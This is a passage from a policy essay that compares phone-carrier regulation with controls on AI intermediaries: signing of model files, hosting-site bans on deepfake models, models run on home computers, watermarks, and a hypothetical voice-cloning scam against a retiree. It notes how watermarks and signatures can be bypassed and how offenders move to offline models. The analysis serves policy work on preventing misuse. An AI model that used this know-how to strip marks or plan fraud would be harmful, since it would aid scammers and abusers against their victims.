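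The companies' evidence supports the shorter estimate. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and thought replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. It said it could switch away from most of the others. Replacing models across a whole economy might still take years if many firms do not know which ones their suppliers use.

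Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to the Chinese developers of the open-weight models they used, so there are no invoices from which to measure how widely American companies use such models. Investigators can trace phone calls, by contrast, because carriers bill one another. A law-abiding company can at least search its own systems for these models and replace any it finds, but a scammer has no reason to do so.

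In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Neither measure would remove copies that companies already have.

### Signing a model file

Developers can sign model files much as carriers sign calls. The developer signs the file's hash and publishes the signature and a certificate with the model. The user calculates the hash of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature. If the check succeeds, a user such as a hospital can be confident that it has the developer's model and not an altered copy. But as with calls, a valid signature doesn't rule out harm, because a developer can also sign a harmful model, such as one built to undress people in images.

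Fine-tuning a model's original parameters changes the file, so the old signature no longer matches. The person who altered it could sign the new version and include the hash of the original, which would give a reliable record of which model each version came from if everyone did it honestly. A LoRA is a separate file, so the original model still passes its signature check, even though adding the LoRA can completely change what the model produces.

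On the phone network, the terminating carrier checks the signature for the person receiving the call. Nobody checks a model's signature for the victim of a fake image, and the person making the image has no reason to care whether the model is genuine. Signing would do more against abuse if hosting sites refused unsigned uploads and verified signers' identities. These rules would help authorities find people who remove safeguards, but they would also end anonymous publishing for everyone else. Unsigned files could still circulate through archives.

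### One download is enough

Every call must go through a carrier, so cutting off the carrier stops further calls, but a user needs a hosting site only once, to download the model. By the time Civitai deleted a typical model for generating images of a celebrity, hundreds of people may already have had the file, and any of them could keep using it or post it again.

Defenders of removal reply that most people will not go to much trouble to get around it. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would hamper the makers of such images, at least for a time. Cui and colleagues found that people who ask for images on 4chan generally lack the skill to make them and depend on a small group of active producers. The busiest producer posted 780 of the 24,105 items in the study. Making videos at home also requires a more powerful graphics card than many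 people own.

But removing a model directly affects the producers, who are the people most likely to know about the archive. People who only make requests never download a model, and one producer with a saved copy can serve many others. The researchers also found guides that took beginners with no knowledge of machine learning through the whole process. Someone who finds the guides too difficult can use a commercial site, and some sites charge as little as six cents an image.

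Legal pressure may also lead some people to avoid intermediaries. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make their own deepfake porn in private as the legal consequences of sharing it grow.

Removing celebrity models probably protects celebrities more than anyone else. Newer tools need only one photograph of the victim, so an abuser no longer has to find or train a LoRA of that person. In the 4chan study, 56% of the items showed people who were not celebrities. To protect them, sites would have to restrict general-purpose undressing models, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary image editors than a file named after an actress is.

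None of this measures how much the Civitai ban reduced abuse. The 4chan data begin eight months after the ban, so they can't be used to compare abuse before and after it. A better study would count new fake images of the same celebrities from early 2025 onward and check whether fake images of other people increased as those of the celebrities fell.

Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should focus on stopping harmful models before they are published. Civitai has had some success with this. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there that were designed to make photorealistic images of children. But they searched names, tags and descriptions, so they could have missed a model whose uploader disguised its purpose.

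## Open-weight models run on the user's own computer

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without any intermediary, whereas even callers who build their own equipment need a carrier to connect their calls. How much this matters for misuse depends on how good a model an ordinary computer can run and how much of a crime someone can commit using only that computer.

### What it takes to run a model at home

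Memory is the main constraint. Developers often publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes. Quantization, which means rounding the parameters to fewer bits, shrinks the file at some cost in quality. At 4 bits each:

70 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 35 billion bytes, or 35 gigabytes

Real files are a little larger, because they keep some parameters at higher precision. The computer also needs memory for the intermediate results it stores for each token of the conversation and reuses for later tokens. For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, these results take about a third of a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens adds more than 3 gigabytes.

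A model's speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read its memory, because an ordinary model uses nearly every parameter for every token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits reads about 40 gigabytes per token. The top MacBook Pro of late 2024 could read 546 gigabytes a second, which allows at most 13 or 14 tokens a second. The article gives 8 to 12 in practice. At ten tokens a second, a 500-word phone script takes just over a minute, and a million tokens takes a little over a day.

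Newer models run on less powerful hardware. Some use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which makes them much faster, and others are smaller. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes running a 17-gigabyte version on a laptop. Voice-cloning models are usually even smaller.

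A good computer for running open-weight models is expensive but easy to find in shops. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a new generation of desktops and laptops built for local AI, the best of which are designed around 128 gigabytes of memory.

### How far home models trail the strongest ones

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Those open-weight models are too large for most home computers to run. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 12 months for models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500.

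Small models have improved quickly since then. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. That equaled the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, and came within one point of open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Artificial Analysis' page *Qwen3.8 27B* now shows a score of 20, apparently because the company has revised the index, so scores from different months can't be compared. OpenAI and Google have released new models since August.

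Benchmarks probably overstate how capable small open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) calls open models "qualitatively less useful" for physicists' work and cites a common estimate that they lag by six months to a year. Running a model at home can also be slow. At its default settings, Willison's copy of Qwen took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle.

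The gap between open-weight models and leading proprietary ones hardly matters for most fraud. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, against OpenAI's GPT-5. The open models did better at following instructions without tools and equally well at tasks that needed a single tool. Writing a scam script to frighten an elderly person is no harder than these tasks.

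The gap matters more for hacking and dangerous biology, where a stronger model may be able to do things that a home model can't. An API provider's checks on such uses are worthwhile, but only temporarily. If the lag stays at about a year, an ability that a provider reserves for vetted customers in December 2026 will be available on home computers around the end of 2027. Hardware won't slow this down much. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the top score among open models that fit on a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on an earlier version of the index in two years, while the laptop's maximum memory did not change.

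### One fraud from end to end

In a hypothetical case, a man in Arizona wants to trick Ruth, a retired teacher in Ohio, out of $9,000. He downloads a language model and a voice-cloning model, then disconnects his computer from the internet. He clones the voice of Ruth's granddaughter from a video she once posted. The language model writes a story about a car accident and an urgent legal bill, along with answers to the questions Ruth is likely to ask.

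He rents an Ohio number from an internet-calling company and phones Ruth. She sends the money by bank transfer to a money mule, someone who lets criminals use their account. The mule converts the money into cryptocurrency and passes it on.

| Step | Intermediary | What it sees | What record it keeps | Can it stop the act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading the models | Hosting site | An internet address, perhaps an account, and which files he took | A download log, if the site keeps one | It can refuse him, but he looks like every other visitor |
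| Making the voice and script | None | Nothing | None, apart from files on his own computer | No |
| Calling Ruth | Originating, intermediate and terminating carriers | The numbers, the time and the length of the call, and for the originating carrier also his account | Call detail records | Yes, but one ordinary call gives them little reason to |
| Sending the money | Ruth's bank | A large payment to someone she has never paid before | Payment record | Yes, by delaying it and phoning her |
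| Receiving and converting it | The mule's bank and a cryptocurrency exchange | The mule's identity, and money that leaves as soon as it arrives | Account and transaction records | Yes, if they freeze it in time |

The download, the call and the payment all leave records, but only the call and the payment can lead investigators from Ruth to the man. Investigators can trace the call using just the number and time shown on Ruth's phone. Her bank statement identifies the receiving bank, which can identify the mule. They may still not find the man, because he may have given the calling company a false name and the mule may never have met him.

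The download log has no such link to Ruth. She cannot tell from a voice which model produced it. Even if she recorded the call and an expert recognized the model, the hosting site could only provide a list of everyone who had downloaded it, possibly millions of people. The log becomes useful once the police have a suspect and want to confirm what he did.

If he had used a commercial voice service, there would have been another account to look up, as in New Hampshire, and another company that could have refused him. He avoided both by working offline. But he still needed a phone company and a bank. Ruth's bank had the best chance of stopping him because it could see that something was unusual before the money left.

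### Five properties that make carriers useful

Regulators can work through carriers because the phone network has five properties, which the AI intermediaries have only in part:

| | Carriers | API providers | Cloud companies | Hosting sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every use must pass through them | Yes, for calls to US phone numbers | Only for closed models | No | No, only the first download, and copies circulate elsewhere |
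| Each use leaves a record | Yes | Usually, though some keep only billing data | The rental does, but not each use of the model | No, only the download |
| The previous party can be identified | Usually, by traceback | The direct customer, but often not a reseller's customer | The direct customer, if the details are genuine | The uploader's account, often under a false name |
| Others can refuse to deal with an offender | Yes, and must once the FCC removes a carrier | Each can, but they have no common register | Each can, but they have no common register | Each can, but other sites may host the same file |
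| A law compels all of them | Yes in the US, and partly abroad through gateway carriers | No | No, apart from narrow rules such as those on chip exports | No, apart from rules on particular content |

Congress could supply some of the missing properties by passing a law that creates a register of API providers, requires cloud companies to keep rental records, and makes resellers name their customers. But once people have the model file, no law can make every use of it pass through a company. Even a perfect register of API providers would contain nothing about the man in Arizona, so the other properties are much less useful without this one.

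Kraakman's conditions for using gatekeepers lead to much the same ranking. For fraud, all four kinds of company meet the condition on deterrence, because penalties reach so few of the people who commit it. The companies differ in their incentives, how reliably they can prevent misconduct, and what detection costs.

- **Carriers** need a legal duty, because those at the sending end profit from illegal calls. They are the most reliable of the four, since a refused caller can try another carrier but can't do without one. Their weak point is detection.
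- **API providers** have some reasons of their own to act, including bad publicity and rivals copying their models. They can read requests, which makes detection cheap on narrow subjects and error-prone on broad ones such as persuasion. They can reliably prevent only what open models can't yet do.
- **Cloud companies** have no more incentive than carriers, and could detect fraud only by reading customers' private data, which is a high price for a control that a home computer defeats.
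- **Hosting sites** had little incentive to act until payment companies pressed one of them. Testing millions of models would be expensive, and a site can't prevent anything after the download.

For Kraakman's condition on reliability, a home computer is worse than a rival supplier, because its owner needs no supplier at all.

Zittrain expected in 2006 that regulators who lost their intermediaries would turn to software developers. They might ask developers to write programs that someone could recall or alter after the user had them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but lawmakers have begun to make the milder request that developers design their systems to mark their own output.

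### Marking what a model makes

Marks on AI output are the nearest counterpart to signatures on phone calls. They come in two main forms, signed provenance data and watermarks.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for provenance data. It works like this:

1. The software that makes or edits a file writes a short record, called a manifest, of which tool it used and whether AI generated the content.
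2. It calculates a hash of the content and adds it to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, attaches a certificate, and usually stores everything inside the file.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether it trusts the certificate's issuer.

Content with a manifest can still be false, just as a signed call can. The manifest is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't carry it, and neither does a recording played over a phone line, much as a call loses its token when it crosses an older link.

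A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. In one common method for text, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half before choosing each token, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by repeating the divisions and counting the green tokens.

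In ordinary text, about half the tokens will be green. For a text of *T* tokens, the standard deviation of the green count is √*T* ÷ 2, so a 200-token text should have 100 green tokens, give or take about seven. A count of 140 is 5.7 standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance in fewer than one text in ten million. Rewriting the text replaces tokens and weakens the evidence. Audio watermarks add a faint pattern across the recording. Cropping may not remove the pattern, but a poor phone line can damage it.

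#### When the user controls the software

Both kinds of mark depend on the software that applies them. A user with a private copy can skip the signing step. The text watermark is usually in the code that picks tokens rather than in the model's parameters, so the same model run with different code produces unmarked text. The original public code for the Stable Diffusion image models added an invisible watermark in a separate step, which users could remove by deleting a line.

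Developers can instead train a watermark into the parameters, which makes it harder to remove. But as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses, people can freely modify and fine-tune open-weight models, and further training can weaken the watermark. Anyone who finds that too difficult can use an older model that has no watermark.

A missing mark therefore proves nothing. Calls are different because the FCC can push carriers toward signing nearly every call, which would make an unsigned one suspicious. No regulator can do the same for content while people make some of it with their own software. Marks are more useful for honest material. For instance, a campaign could sign its candidate's real speeches so that journalists could verify a clip that voters doubted.

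#### The duties of 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output as AI-generated in a way machines can detect, where technically feasible. Systems already on the market got a few extra months to comply. Open-source systems have no general exemption from this duty.

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on the same day. It covers systems with more than a million monthly users and requires hidden marks in images, video and sound, but not in text. A developer that learns a licensee has removed its system's ability to add the marks must revoke the license. From January 2027, model-hosting sites may not knowingly offer systems that don't apply the marks. This is the closest AI counterpart yet to a rule that carriers refuse unsigned calls. The word "knowingly" weakens it, because a site that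 never checks the systems it hosts will seldom know which ones don't apply the marks.

These laws should make marks common on the output of large commercial services. They would not have helped Ruth, because the man in Arizona would not have complied, and she had only the sound on her phone, not a file she could check.

### Who would still be caught, and who would move

People who favor controls on AI intermediaries argue that most offenders use whatever is convenient, and the known cases support them. The man who cloned Biden's voice used a commercial service with a credit card on file. A Russian propaganda operation went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI had exposed it. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers of 2025 used Claude, presumably because it was better at the work than the Chinese open-weight models they could have run on their own machines, where no American company would have seen them.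 Most people who request fake sexual images on 4chan can't make them and depend on a few producers.

However, almost all of these cases were discovered because somebody used a hosted service or posted in public. API providers can report only misuse that passes through their servers. If half of all scammers had switched to running models on their own computers, the providers' reports would look much the same. Records of what police find on seized computers would give a fairer sample.

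Opponents argue that controls push the most harmful users toward local models while burdening everyone else. Ansari cites support for this view from Gomes, who concludes that restricting open-weight models without matching controls on hardware only displaces the risk, and Alexander, who argues that efficient open models have already made control through computing power partly obsolete. There are signs of such displacement. The life-science platform that Anthropic banned sent its biology questions to more permissive models, and some 4chan users are learning to make deepfakes privately as the legal risks of sharing them grow. Neither case shows how many people move, and the platform kept returning to Claude, so displacement can be partial.

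A user who switches to a model on their own computer is also harder to monitor. If the Russian operatives had written their progress reports with such a model instead of ChatGPT, OpenAI would not have had those reports to learn from.

People disagree partly about whether to count offenders or harm. Suppose 900 casual offenders do one unit of harm each and 100 determined ones do 50 each. If controls stop 80% of the casual offenders and 10% of the determined ones, the number of offenders falls by 73% and the harm falls by 21%. Supporters could truthfully say that the controls stopped most offenders, and opponents could truthfully say that most of the harm continued. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

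Some controls burden legitimate users far more than others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists what people gain from running models themselves. Organizations can keep sensitive data on their own premises and work without a reliable connection. Developers can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and security teams can use them to look for weaknesses without depending on a few closed providers. Restricting downloads would put these benefits at risk and would do little against fraud, because the models already in circulation are good enough for it. Account checks at API providers, matched to the danger of the use, would burden legitimate users far less and still catch careless offenders.

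The case for controlling release is stronger for models with the most dangerous abilities, because no check can reach every user once the weights are published. Even a six-month delay could give defenders time to fix software that the model could attack.

### Controls where the harm arrives

However fraudsters write their scripts, they have to reach the victim and collect the money. Carriers, banks and online platforms can therefore help stop fraud whether the fraudster used Claude, a model on a home computer or no AI at all. Stricter vetting of customers who rent phone numbers would have protected Ruth better than anything a hosting site could do.

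Banks are probably the most promising of the three. US law generally requires a bank to refund a transfer that a thief makes without the customer's permission, but not one the customer was tricked into making. Ruth would therefore have no general right to a refund of her $9,000, and her bank would have less reason to question the payment. In Britain, banks have had to reimburse most victims of such scams since October 2024, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks share the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for mules among its customers, much as the FCC wants carriers to look at who sends them calls.

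Australia went further in 2025 by passing a law that can require banks, phone companies and online platforms to act against scams. Covering them together makes sense because each holds different evidence. A platform may know that an account is fake, the phone company may know that a number is new, and the bank may know that the customer has never paid this person before.

These controls also have drawbacks. Banks that cover fraud losses will delay honest payments more often, and may close the accounts of people whose income is irregular. But a delayed payment can still go through the next day, and a bank can ask its customer about it directly. Checking one unusual transfer intrudes less on people's privacy than storing everything they write to an AI model.

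Intermediaries don't help with every kind of misuse. Someone who makes fake sexual images of a classmate and keeps them at home uses no carrier, bank or platform. A hacker breaks in through the victim's own network, so the defense is mostly better software. Someone trying to build a biological weapon may have to buy DNA from a synthesis company, and many of these companies screen their orders, but a single failure could be catastrophic. In these cases there may be no later intermediary to rely on, so the safeguards developers apply before publishing a model matter more than they do for fraud.
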